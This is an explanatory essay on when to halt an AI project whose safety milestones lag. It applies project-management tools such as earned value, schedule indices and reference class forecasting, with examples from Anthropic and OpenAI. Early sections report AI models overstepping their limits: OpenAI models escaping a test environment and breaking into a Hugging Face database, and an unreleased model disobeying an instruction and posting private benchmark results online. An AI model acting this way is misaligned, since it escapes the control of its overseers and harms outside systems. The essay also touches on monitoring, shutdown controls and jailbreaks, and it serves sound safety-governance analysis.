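# Criteria for Halting an AI Project That Is Behind on Its Safety Milestones

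## What does it mean for an AI project to be behind on safety?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the first training stage of its next model would start in January instead of November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to tighten its security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches human values and intent.

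An AI project is behind on safety when the developer is due to take a step, or the model has in effect already taken it, before the work meant to make that step safe is finished. The work might be a defence against theft or a system for monitoring the model. Criteria for halting are the rules that a developer, or someone with power over the developer, uses to decide what should wait until the work is finished. Engineers and contract lawyers have long had such rules for late projects, but they apply only partly to AI. One reason is how developers build models.

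### The stages of a model, and the safety work each one needs

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a large model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a great mass of data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the result as a very large predictor whose abilities later techniques bring out, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. One of those techniques is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and the training software rewards it for success. The developer's staff then use the model for practical work, including writing code for its successors. The developer usually releases the model to customers last.

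Pretraining produces the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. Much of the safety work due before pretraining is therefore security. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It is also reworking its pretraining data to improve alignment, and before it uses a new algorithm in training, it checks whether people could still monitor the resulting model.

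During a reinforcement learning run, a model's actions may affect systems outside the training environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Since then, OpenAI has trained its frontier models, those among the most capable so far, with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that alignment is less certain during training, so the company relies more heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Monitoring is of little use if the model can't be stopped, and OpenAI has built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language report by IT之家.

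Isolating the model becomes impractical once employees work with it, because they want it to have access to the company's code and internal chat. The company then has to rely more on alignment and live monitoring. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI then withdrew the model.

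Releasing a model opens it to strangers, some of them malicious. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described how users could "jailbreak" a model by using certain patterns of dialogue to get around its restrictions. Getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably without refusing nearly everything was then an open problem. Safety work at this stage includes filters that detect misuse and red teams, testers who try to defeat the safeguards before attackers do.

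A single overall figure for "safety progress" can mislead, because a two-month delay in weight security is a good reason to postpone pretraining, while the same delay in a misuse filter is a poor one.

### Milestones, gates, triggers and restart tests

A *safety milestone* is a defined piece of safety work with a deadline, which can be a date or a stage of development, and a test of whether the work is finished. For example, a milestone might require that by 15 October, hired testers who start with an ordinary employee's login have tried for two weeks to copy the model's weights and failed. "Improve security" is not a milestone because it has no deadline or test.

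A *gate* is a point that the project may not pass until stated conditions are met. In the example, pretraining does not begin until the testers have tried and failed. A *trigger* is an observable event or number that requires a halt or a review under a rule. It can be a missed date or something unscheduled, such as a high score on a test of hacking skill. The *restart test* is the set of conditions that must be met before halted work may resume. It may need to be stricter than the original milestone, since an incident often reveals a gap in the original test.

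If training doesn't depend on meeting a safety milestone, a developer can miss the date and keep training. OpenAI does make some later steps conditional, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside users. It also set a fairly concrete condition for restarting work in August 2026, when it kept many computing jobs paused until it had moved them to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

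Anthropic's January date is looser. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei as saying the company will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and ...". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work counts as ready. Anthropic may well have detailed internal tests, but outsiders who cannot see them cannot tell whether the company met its standard or lowered it.

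### The late work and the work that has to stop

In most projects, the work that is late is also the work that might be cancelled. For example, a city whose new payroll system is two years behind must decide whether to keep paying for it. If the city cancels, it loses what it has spent and saves the rest of the budget.

A developer of frontier models works on making its model more capable and making it safe at the same time. When the safety work falls behind, the delay has to count as a reason to stop the capability work. Cancelling the late safety work instead would save money but leave a capable model with fewer protections, which is worse than doing nothing.

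When the security team misses its date, the pretraining team sits idle even though it did nothing wrong. Everyone who is waiting then has an interest in hearing that the security work is good enough. In an ordinary late project, the people under pressure at least want what they are building to work, because the customer will use it.

It also changes how a sensible manager assigns staff. A sponsor who has lost faith in late work takes people off it, whereas Anthropic added people. Mathur reported that the company moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from capability teams, onto safety and security projects, and is now moving more than 100 others. These moves may not shorten the delay, since newcomers to a late project usually slow it down for a while before they help.

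A halt therefore has to be selective. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved jobs into its secured environments. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones, but it exempts alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt.

Safety work is hard to separate from capability work, even in good faith. Training that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and easier to sell. Some safety research also needs new training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company held back its largest planned RL run but continued smaller runs to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. A rule that stops "capability work" will probably fail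 unless someone has listed in advance which jobs count.

A pause only provides time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that writes AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He added that companies had to use the extra time to put in place serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

### Two kinds of lateness

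The simplest way to be late is to miss a date on the calendar. Safety work can also be late because the danger it should contain has arrived early. A made-up case shows how the two come apart:

A project might plan for its monitoring system to pass its test on 30 June and expect the model to learn to break into well-defended networks in September. The monitoring system passes on schedule, but by then the model has had that ability since 1 April.

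The monitoring team is on schedule, but for 90 days the company has had a model it could not properly monitor. If *D* is the safeguard's planned date, *S* is the date it passes its test, and *C* is the date the model gains the ability in question, then calendar lateness is *S* − *D*, which is zero here. The lateness that matters for safety is *S* − *C*, which is 90 days. A team can also miss its date without leaving anyone less protected. If the monitoring slips to August but the ability arrives in September as planned, the safeguard is still ready before it is needed.

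Pausing training delays *C* but doesn't change *S* unless the company also puts more effort into the safeguard. The calendar date *D* is useful mainly as a warning, because a slipping schedule may be the first sign that *S* will come after *C*.

Company policies mostly concern the second kind of lateness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed as a common element a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the safeguards for them are ready. The Carnegie Endowment primer calls such promises if-then commitments and recommends that a developer forecast when a dangerous ability will appear, then work backwards from that date to plan the safeguards.

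*C* is hard to forecast. Pachocki wrote that the levels at which past models gained new abilities were not obvious in advance. He expects further abilities soon, and conceded that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. The pace of progress can also change after a plan is made. According to WPXI, METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If progress toward a dangerous ability sped up by the same amount, an ability that had looked twelve months away would be about six months away, and the safety team could not tell this from its own schedule.

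Measurement errs in the same direction, because a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may succeed when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools. The real *C* can therefore fall well before the recorded one. The primer's remedy is a buffer: the developer acts when tests suggest that the ability is near.

Pachocki would remove the date from the rule. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he proposed that developers agree on limits to capability and not cross them until their means of understanding and monitoring AI reach a concrete milestone. He would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such limits have an advantage over calendar dates because they still hold if AI advances faster than expected. But by Pachocki's own account,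 nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Developers would therefore have to set the limit well below the level that worries people, and agree on how far below.

### From a review to termination

A developer that finds itself behind has more choices than stopping or carrying on. The table sets them out roughly in order of severity.

| Response | What stops | Who may act | Main cost |
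|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with a review | Nothing yet | Developer; a funder at a scheduled review | Staff time, and the added risk if the review is wrong |
| Pause one workload | A single experiment or training environment | Developer | Delay for one team |
| Pause a training run | Pretraining or an RL run | Developer; a regulator where the law allows it | Idle computers and a smaller lead over rivals |
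| Hold a release | Access for customers | Developer; a regulator where the law allows it | Lost revenue |
| Pull back a deployed model | Some uses, some users or all access | Developer; a regulator or court with the power to order it | Revenue and customers' trust |
| Terminate | The project or contract | Developer; a funder, for the work it pays for | The money already spent, and perhaps the safety work too |

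How well a response protects against harm depends on which safeguard is late, not only on how strict the response is. If weight security is late, delaying the release does little, because a thief can take the weights from the developer's own machines. The Carnegie Endowment primer concludes that a developer unable to secure a model with a dangerous ability should not even store it, which probably means pausing while the ability is still some way off. If only the misuse filters are late, delaying the release may be enough. Sambad English reported that Anthropic held back the general release of some advanced models and separately limited its own staff's use of one while testing continued.

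A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls access. OpenAI (2024) gave this as a reason for offering GPT-3 through its own service, since it could not have adjusted access after discovering a harmful use if it had published the weights. For a model with public weights, release is the last point at which the developer can enforce a safety requirement.

The developer can act at every step, though its safety staff may not make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A funder that pays in instalments can refuse the next one, but this stops at most the work that depends on its money. Shareholders in a listed company have no instalments to withhold.

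In the United States, a general power for regulators to block training is so far only a proposal. Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop training, internal use and commercial release when they judge the risk unacceptable. A state can already sue after an incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

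Most of what is known about how a halt harms a developer's business comes from the developers themselves. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that holding back the first version of Claude, Anthropic's model, for roughly six months had "real commercial consequences".

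These claims are plausible, but the people making them have an interest in appearing to have made a sacrifice. The stock market doesn't help verify the claims. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the January announcement, but Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors priced the delay.

Termination is the least detailed step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That statement ties stopping to a change in belief, with no specific trigger. Ending a project also would not remove the danger by itself, since the weights would still exist and somebody would have to guard or delete them.

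## How can anyone tell how much of the safety work is done?

Project managers usually describe progress as percentage complete, the share of the planned work that the team has done and someone has accepted. Spending is a poor guide to it. *What EVM Is*, part of a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a contractor who must lay four miles of railway track in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks the contractor has laid one mile, so the job is 25% complete with one week left. The contractor has spent only $2 million, which would look like a saving to anyone tracking spending alone.

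Track comes in miles. Safety work has no natural unit, so its percentage depends on what the developer agrees to count.

### Four counting rules

The simplest rule measures progress by effort spent. If the budget is 100 staff-months and the team has used 56, the work counts as 56% complete. This figure rises even if the team achieves nothing, so it is nearly useless for deciding whether to halt the project.

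The developer can also ask the team for an estimate. The engineers building a monitoring system know which parts are flimsy and can take that into account. But they can't allow for problems they don't know about, and if a low figure would delay a training run, they will feel pressure to give a high one.

Weighted milestones leave less to judgement. A manager assigns points to each milestone before work starts, and the team earns them when it reaches that milestone. A monitoring system worth 20 points might earn 5 for a design, 5 for a working prototype and 10 for catching a set share of planted misbehaviour. The weights matter a lot, because if the design and prototype were worth 15 of the 20 points, the system could be rated 75% complete before anyone knew whether it caught anything.

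Under the strictest rule, 0/100, a piece of work earns no points until someone accepts it, and then earns them all. *Summary Of Measures Of Earned Value*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, roughly ranks measures by preference, with fixed formulas such as 0/100 at the top. A plain percentage estimate ranks second from last and is satisfactory only if it rests on objective metrics. The fixed formulas also include 50/50, which gives half the points for starting a task. This is risky for safety work, since a team could start every task, finish none and report the work as 50% done.

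The 0/100 rule suits only short tasks, because a six-month task would show zero progress for six months and then jump to 100 percent. GAO's *EVM Process* describes detailed tasks as typically lasting four to six weeks. A developer can probably divide moving its computers behind tighter access controls into tasks that short, but alignment research is harder to divide.

### Planned value, earned value and the schedule index

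Earned value management compares these counts with the schedule. *Planned value* is the number of points the team should have finished by a given date. *Earned value* is the number it has finished, under whichever counting rule applies. The schedule performance index, or SPI, is one divided by the other:

SPI = earned value ÷ planned value

An SPI of 1 means the work is on schedule, and anything lower means it is behind. Dividing earned value by the effort spent gives a similar index for cost, and managers use that index in forecasting.

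In an invented example, a developer plans safety work worth 100 points, spread evenly over 12 months and 100 staff-months. By month 6, the team should have completed 50 points. It reports 48, but only 35 have passed an outside test, and it has used 56 staff-months.

| Safety work | Total points | Planned by month 6 | Team's figure | Passed outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 30 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
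| Monitoring | 25 | 12.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Misuse filters | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Alignment tests | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shutdown control | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 48 | 35 |

SPI is 48 ÷ 50 = 0.96 using the team's figure, a delay most managers would ignore, but 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70 using the tested figure. If the developer had a rule to halt below 0.80, training would stop only if the rule used the tested figure. Measuring progress by effort would make the project appear ahead of schedule, because the team has used 56 staff-months against 50 planned.

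The tested figure is better for a halting decision, because nobody outside the team has seen the other 13 points work. It can be unfair to the team, though, because some of those points may be finished work waiting for a tester, which a second tester might clear in two weeks. Work that failed the test has to go back to the engineers, which takes longer. A reviewer needs to know how many of the 13 points are in each group before concluding that the team is slow.

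SPI also becomes less useful towards the end of a project. Planned value stops rising at month 12, when it reaches 100. If the team earned its hundredth point in month 18, SPI would be 1.00 for a project six months late. Anyone using the index also needs to see the dates.

### Why projects stay almost done

Many projects seem to keep pace with the plan until they are nearly finished and then stall, which researchers call the 90% syndrome. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes projects that reach about 90% completion on schedule but take about twice as long as planned overall.

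Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, built a computer simulation of software development and applied it to a NASA project. He traced the syndrome to a combination of underestimating the job and not seeing progress well enough to measure it. Suppose a team budgets 100 staff-months for work that will take 160, and reports the share of the budget it has used because it has no better measure of progress. After 90 staff-months, it reports that the work is 90% done when it is only 56% done, and the supposed last 10% takes another 70 staff-months.

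Ford and Sterman also looked at real chip projects. One, which they call Rattlesnake, had a 34-week schedule with no allowance for redesign. At week 34 it was apparently 79% complete. Tests of the prototype then exposed major faults. The designers revised the chip, but tests of the second prototype exposed more, and the project finished in week 81. Another, Python, was 73% complete at its deadline in week 39. Its pace then halved, from 1.8% to 0.9% a week, and it finished in week 69.

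Ford and Sterman simulated the Python project with ample staff and it still stalled, so a staff shortage cannot be the whole explanation. In their model, the project stalls because errors are discovered late. A design error passes into the layout and the prototype before a tester notices it, and the correction then has to go through every stage again. The simulated team did 55% more work than the project's nominal scope.

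In *The Rework Cycle* (1993), the consultant Cooper uses the term "undiscovered rework" for work that everyone counts as done because nobody has found the errors in it yet. He calculated that under fairly typical conditions an honest manager might report that a project was 90% done when the true figure was 75% or 80%. The gap could be much wider earlier on, with a report of 70% when the true figure was only 30%. He defined the true figure as the hours spent so far divided by the hours the project eventually took, which nobody knows until the end.

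One of Cooper's clients had 1,000 people on a project that seemed between two-thirds and three-quarters complete. A year later it seemed no further along. Cooper estimated that the team had actually gone from about 30% to about 60%, but had spent much of the year finding and correcting faults in work it had already counted as done.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Cooper's come from his own firm's models, and he conceded that smoothly running projects rarely call in consultants. Ford and Sterman studied two chip projects and Abdel-Hamid studied one NASA project, which are not a representative sample, and none of this research covers AI safety. But the mechanism applies wherever errors take time to find, and safety work has many such errors, as when a filter seems finished until somebody thinks of a new way around it.

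The problem may be worse in AI. Cooper found the least rework in commercial software, which often adapted earlier products, and the most in advanced military aerospace, where design teams typically reworked their designs at least four full times. Safeguards for a new frontier model seem closer to the aerospace end. Developers also build many of these safeguards while the model is still changing. In Ford and Sterman's simulation, increasing the overlap between a project's stages by 50% cut its duration by 22% but raised the errors left at completion from 5% to 6.7% of its scope.

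Schedule pressure also makes the errors harder to find. An engineer at a large manufacturer told Ford and Sterman that his team had skipped a formal search for the ways a part could fail, saying, "We just don't have time to do it." Searching for possible failures is a large part of a safety team's work.

Testing earlier helps a team see how much of the work is done. Neimeier's *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model* (1994), citing a book by Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, reports that real progress in software generally becomes known only at about 80% complete, when the team tests the parts separately and then together. One of Cooper's clients did much of its testing earlier, and Cooper reported that total time and cost fell significantly even though the tests cost more.

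A developer can also record how often work counted as finished has to be redone. In Cooper's example, 350 of 500 revised drawings or documents needed revising again, so only 30% of that round was finished. If outside testers later reopened a fifth of the safeguards they had accepted in the invented project, its 35 points would be worth about 28. Early in a project, the developer has little history to calculate this rate from, and a new kind of attack could make the old rate irrelevant.

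### An average can hide an open door

Even an accurate percentage may be a poor measure of protection. Suppose a thief could reach the model's weights by 20 routes and the security team has closed 19. The work is 95% complete, but a thief who finds the last route can still steal the weights.

The invented project has the same problem. Its misuse filters are 5 points ahead of plan, which offsets a third of the shortfall in weight security. If the remaining 15 points of monitoring had passed by month 6, SPI would have been exactly 1.00, even with no tested weight security.

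Some safety work provides most of its protection before it is finished. If a dangerous request has to get past three filters, and each independently stops 90% of such requests, then two filters stop 99% and all three stop 99.9%. With two of the three built, the work is 67% complete but already stops 99% of dangerous requests. This depends on the filters failing independently. A single trick that gets past all three would leave the user no safer than one filter would.

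The best way around the averaging problem is to make some items mandatory at each gate, whatever the total score. OpenAI already has a condition like this in its April 2025 framework, under which it does not deploy a model it classes as "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, the condition also applies during development.

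Someone still has to decide what "sufficiently" means and which items belong on the list, and the list will omit any route that nobody has thought of. If every item were mandatory, a trivial unfinished one would stop the project, and managers would soon get used to granting exceptions. The best compromise is probably a short list of mandatory items for each stage, with the percentage used to manage the rest.

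### The amount of work can change

A railway contractor knows that the job is four miles long, but a safety team may find halfway through that the new model has a capability the plan didn't cover and needs another safeguard. If the invented project's total rose from 100 points to 140, its 35 tested points would be 25% of the work instead of 35%. SPI at month 6 would still be 0.70 if the plan put all 40 extra points after that month, because planned value at month 6 would still be 50.

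*An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Software Size Increase* (Baker, 1992) describes an experiment in which graduate students managed a simulated software project that grew from 320 to 610 tasks. For one group, the project grew gradually up to day 100. The other group learned of the whole increase at once, after the day 80 report. Baker concluded that a more accurate picture of a project's size and real progress significantly improved the schedule. The subjects were students playing a game, and their project only grew in size. In an AI project, the new work may also be of a kind the team has never done.

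Ordinary project control offers a partial answer, which GAO calls "rolling wave" planning. Planners describe distant work in broad terms, give it a budget, and break it into detailed tasks as it gets closer. A safety team could do the same, using the latest capability tests to re-estimate the total work at each review. It should also recheck finished work, because a monitoring system that passed with last year's model may fail with this one, which would reduce earned value.

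Developers can abuse the option to restate the total. One that is badly behind can issue a new plan with later dates and return its SPI to 1 without finishing any more work. Publishing the original plan alongside the new one makes this easy to spot, but it doesn't help with abilities that nobody has discovered yet, because neither plan can include them.

### Research and fault counts

Some safety milestones are open research problems, such as finding a method that reliably shows whether a model is hiding its intentions from its testers. Nobody knows whether that will take 20 staff-months or 2,000, or whether it is possible, so assigning it 15 points out of 100 would be arbitrary.

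The team can still plan individual experiments and count those it completes, which helps its manager see whether the researchers are on schedule. But a completed experiment may show only that an idea doesn't work, and after ten such results the team may be no closer to a method. For a halting decision, it seems better to leave the milestone out of the percentage and ask whether the method exists and has passed its test. The drawback is that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how late the work will be.

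Counting fixed faults has a related weakness, because the count doesn't show what share of the faults were fixed. Mathur reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That shows a lot of activity, but the number could be high because the company searched thoroughly or because its systems had many flaws.

Statistics can sometimes provide an estimate of the total number of faults. Suppose two teams search the same system separately. One finds 60 faults and the other finds 50, with 30 appearing on both lists. The second team found half of the faults the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams found 80, leaving about 20 undiscovered.

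The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If both teams use the same AI model to look for faults, they will tend to find the same ones, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also counts a trivial fault the same as one that exposes the weights.

### Any target can be gamed

Once the decision to continue training depends on the percentage of safety work completed, people have a reason to raise that number. They can do so without lying, by finishing the easy pieces first or by splitting a simple task into several that each count toward the total, though some will lie as well. In *The Liar's Club*, Ford and Sterman (2003) examine how engineers who know that work must be redone hide this from managers and colleagues, which makes the 90% syndrome worse and lowers the quality of the product.

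An outside acceptance test is the strongest defence, especially with the 0/100 rule, because the team then gets no credit based on its own opinion of its work. The tester has to be able to fail the work without losing the contract, which is doubtful if the developer chooses and pays the tester. Fixing the points at which work earns credit before it starts also prevents the team from moving them to match whatever it has already finished.

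A team that knows the test can still design the system to pass it. If the testers always try the same 200 harmful prompts, the engineers can block those 200 and pass. Testers can keep the prompts secret and change them each time, but then the rounds may differ in difficulty, and a rise from 35 to 45 points may reflect an easier test.

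## When is a forecast of completion reasonable?

Whether to halt depends on how long the remaining safety work will take, as well as how much has passed its tests. A developer that is 15 points behind at month 6 might let training continue if the safety team could catch up by month 12, but not if it would need until month 17. The people who are behind usually make the forecast, so someone else has to check it.

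### The pace that a forecast requires

The invented safety project had a plan for 100 points of work in 12 months, using 100 staff-months. At month 6 it had 35 tested points and had used 56 staff-months. The *cost performance index*, or CPI, is earned value divided by the effort spent:

CPI = 35 ÷ 56 = 0.625

Each staff-month has produced 0.625 points instead of the planned one. Dividing the whole job by this index gives the *estimate at completion*, the total effort the project will need if the team continues at the same rate:

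Estimate at completion = 100 ÷ 0.625 = 160 staff-months

The *to-complete index* is the remaining work divided by the remaining budget. It shows how productive the team must become to finish within a given total. Oracle's *About To-Complete Performance Index (TCPI)* gives one version based on the original budget and another based on the latest estimate. Using the original budget:

To-complete index = (100 − 35) ÷ (100 − 56) = 65 ÷ 44 = 1.48

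The completion date usually matters more than the effort when deciding whether to halt a project. Dividing the planned duration of 12 months by the schedule index of 0.70 gives a forecast of 17.1 months. The team's own figure of 48 points gives an index of 0.96 and a forecast of 12.5 months, which sounds like a minor delay.

| Measure at month 6 | Tested figure (35 points) | Team's figure (48 points) |
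|---|---|---|
| Cost performance index | 0.625 | 0.86 |
| Estimate at completion | 160 staff-months | 117 staff-months |
| To-complete index, original budget | 1.48 | 1.18 |
| Forecast finish | Month 17.1 | Month 12.5 |
| Pace needed to finish on time, compared with pace so far | 1.86 times | 1.08 times |

The last row is probably the easiest to explain to a board. The team has been finishing 5.8 tested points a month and would have to finish 10.8 a month from now on.

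A forecast for the whole project can also hide a later date for one part of it. The team credits itself with 10 of the 15 points it had planned for weight security, so by that figure the work will take 12 ÷ 0.67 = 18 months. None of it has passed an outside test, so if only tested work counted, the formula would divide by zero and give no date. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* points out that a manager can move unspent money between pieces of work, but not time. Finishing the misuse filters three months early doesn't bring the security work forward unless the people who built the filters can also do the security work.

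### The auditors' check

The cost performance index (CPI) is the value of the work a contractor has done per dollar spent. The to-complete index is the value of the work it must do per remaining dollar to meet its cost estimate. GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, uses the rule of thumb that an estimate is too optimistic if the to-complete index is more than 5 percentage points higher than the CPI. In GAO's example, a contractor that has produced 90 cents' worth of work per dollar would have to produce $1.20 worth to meet its estimate, an improvement GAO considers unlikely.

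The invented team fails this check badly if it still promises to finish within 100 staff-months, because its to-complete index of 1.48 is about 85 points above 0.625. If it forecasts 130 staff-months instead, the index is 65 ÷ (130 − 56) = 0.88, which is still 25 points above 0.625. Any forecast below about 152 staff-months would fail.

A forecast of 160 automatically passes the check, since it assumes the team will keep working at its past rate. The check can therefore identify a forecast that conflicts with the team's record, but it can't show whether that record is a good guide to the remaining work.

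A forecast that assumes a faster pace can still be reasonable. GAO tells analysts to look for evidence behind the expected improvement, and the invented project could have such evidence. The 13 untested points may only need a tester, and the pace may already have risen. GAO cites research in which averages over about three months predicted costs better than averages over six to twelve months, especially in the middle of a project. If the team earned 12 of its tested points in the first three months and 23 in the next three, its recent pace would be 7.7 points a month, and at that pace it would finish in month 14.5.

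Hiring more staff is weaker evidence that a forecast of completion is reasonable. GAO describes a US military programme to build an airborne laser, which took on more staff in March 2003. The schedule stopped slipping for a while, but the overspend grew. The contractor still forecast no overrun at completion, although the programme was already almost $300 million over budget. GAO forecast a final overrun of between $400 million and almost $1 billion.

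The 5-point threshold is only a rule of thumb for cost. A developer could apply the same comparison to pace but would have to choose its own limit. Most teams could probably reach 1.08 times their past pace, but a forecast that requires 1.86 times needs a specific explanation.

### How well past performance predicts the end

These forecasts assume that the CPI at month 6 will be close to the CPI at the end. Project managers often cite a "stability rule", under which the index changes little once a project is 20% complete. *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015) traces the rule to a 1993 study of 155 US defence contracts by Heise and the accounting researcher David Christensen. It was later writers, not Christensen and Heise, who called the result a rule and claimed that it held for other projects.

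Researchers have also disagreed about what "stable" means. In the 1993 study, a contract was stable if the gap between its highest and lowest CPI from the 20% point onward was less than 0.2. Christensen and Templin (2002) examined 240 contracts and asked whether the final CPI was within 0.10 of its value at 20% complete. A third definition allows a change of 10% of the earlier value. The choice makes a large difference to the invented project, which is 35% complete with a CPI of 0.625:

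| Meaning of "stable" | Possible final CPI | Total effort, staff-months |
|---|---|---|
| All later values within a range of 0.2 | 0.425 to 0.825 | 121 to 235 |
| Final value within 0.10 | 0.525 to 0.725 | 138 to 190 |
| Final value within 10% | 0.563 to 0.688 | 145 to 178 |

Under all three definitions, the project cannot finish within its original budget of 100 staff-months. A stable index is therefore strong evidence that the project will exceed that budget, but much weaker evidence for any particular finish date.

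The rule may not hold for safety work. Henderson and Zwikael (2008) studied 45 small construction and information technology projects in Britain, Israel and Australia. According to Petter and colleagues, the index in these projects usually settled very late, often after 80% completion. Even for defence contracts, forecasts based on earned value did not stay within 10% of the final cost until about 70% completion, according to an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108*. Earlier studies had put that point at 50% to 55% for forecasts based on the CPI. A developer deciding at 35% completion can't count on that accuracy.

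The defence research also has a selection problem. Petter and colleagues, like Christensen before them, left out contracts whose budgets had been reset, because a reset restarts the measurements. This removed 165 of their initial 822 contracts. Contracts in serious trouble seem the most likely to need a new budget, so the published stability figures probably describe contracts that stayed closer to plan. The figures may not apply to a safety project that has just rewritten its plan, because it resembles the excluded contracts.

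When the index changes, it usually gets worse, so GAO treats a forecast based on the CPI alone as roughly the best case. For the worst case, it divides the remaining work by the product of the cost and schedule indices. In the invented project, that product is 0.625 × 0.70 = 0.4375, and the total effort comes to 56 + 65 ÷ 0.4375 = 205 staff-months. With the same number of staff, the team would finish around month 22. The CPI forecast of 17.1 months is therefore at the favourable end of the range, even though it is well above the team's forecast of 12.5.

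### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take even when nobody is pressing them for an early date. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students' average prediction was 33.9 days, and their average estimate if everything went as poorly as it possibly could was 48.6 days. They took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

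Worst-case forecasts matter most for a halting rule, because a board might ask its safety team for a pessimistic date and treat it as a safe limit. When students forecast when they would finish their theses, even their pessimistic dates were a week too early on average. A thesis is a small job for one person, so the error may be a different size for a safety programme. But the programme's pessimistic date will probably also be too early, and a safety team has the added incentive to please the people waiting for it.

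Buehler and his colleagues found that people making predictions thought mostly about their plans for the task and rarely about how similar tasks had gone. When they asked participants to recall past assignments and connect them to the current one, most of the optimism disappeared. Observers predicting when someone else would finish tended to expect delays, which is a good reason to have someone outside the team make a second forecast.

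### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting requires a comparison with past projects. The forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each one missed its plan, and adjusts the new plan accordingly. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned it into a planning method and described its first use in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006).

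That first use was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and had raised it to £320 million to allow for surprises. Based on past rail projects, they needed to add 40% to the base for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance, which gave totals of £357 million and £400 million. The city opened a shortened line in 2014 for £776 million. It had changed the route by then, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the reference-class estimates were closer to the final cost than the promoters' estimate, though still far below it.

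In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used records of real projects to compare reference class forecasting with earned value forecasts and computer simulations. The reference class forecasts were the most accurate for both cost and time. That supports using the method where there are suitable past projects, but someone still has to decide which ones are suitable, and a team under pressure can pick projects that went well.

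The two chip projects that Ford and Sterman studied show how the method would work for the invented project. One took 2.38 times its planned duration and the other 1.77 times, so a project planned for 12 months would finish in about month 29 or month 21. Two projects are far too few for a real reference class, but both give a later finish than the 17.1 months estimated from the team's tested progress.

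### The second clock

Because a safeguard can be on schedule and still come too late, a developer also has to compare the completion forecast with a second clock, the expected arrival of the dangerous capability. Neither date is certain, so the comparison has to use probabilities. Suppose the developer expects the dangerous capability in month 14, with a standard deviation of 2 months. For a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, this means about a two-thirds chance that it arrives between months 12 and 16. Suppose also that the safety forecast has a standard deviation of 3 months. If the two dates are independent, the chance that safety finishes first is:

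P(safety first) = Φ((expected capability date − expected safety date) ÷ √(2² + 3²))

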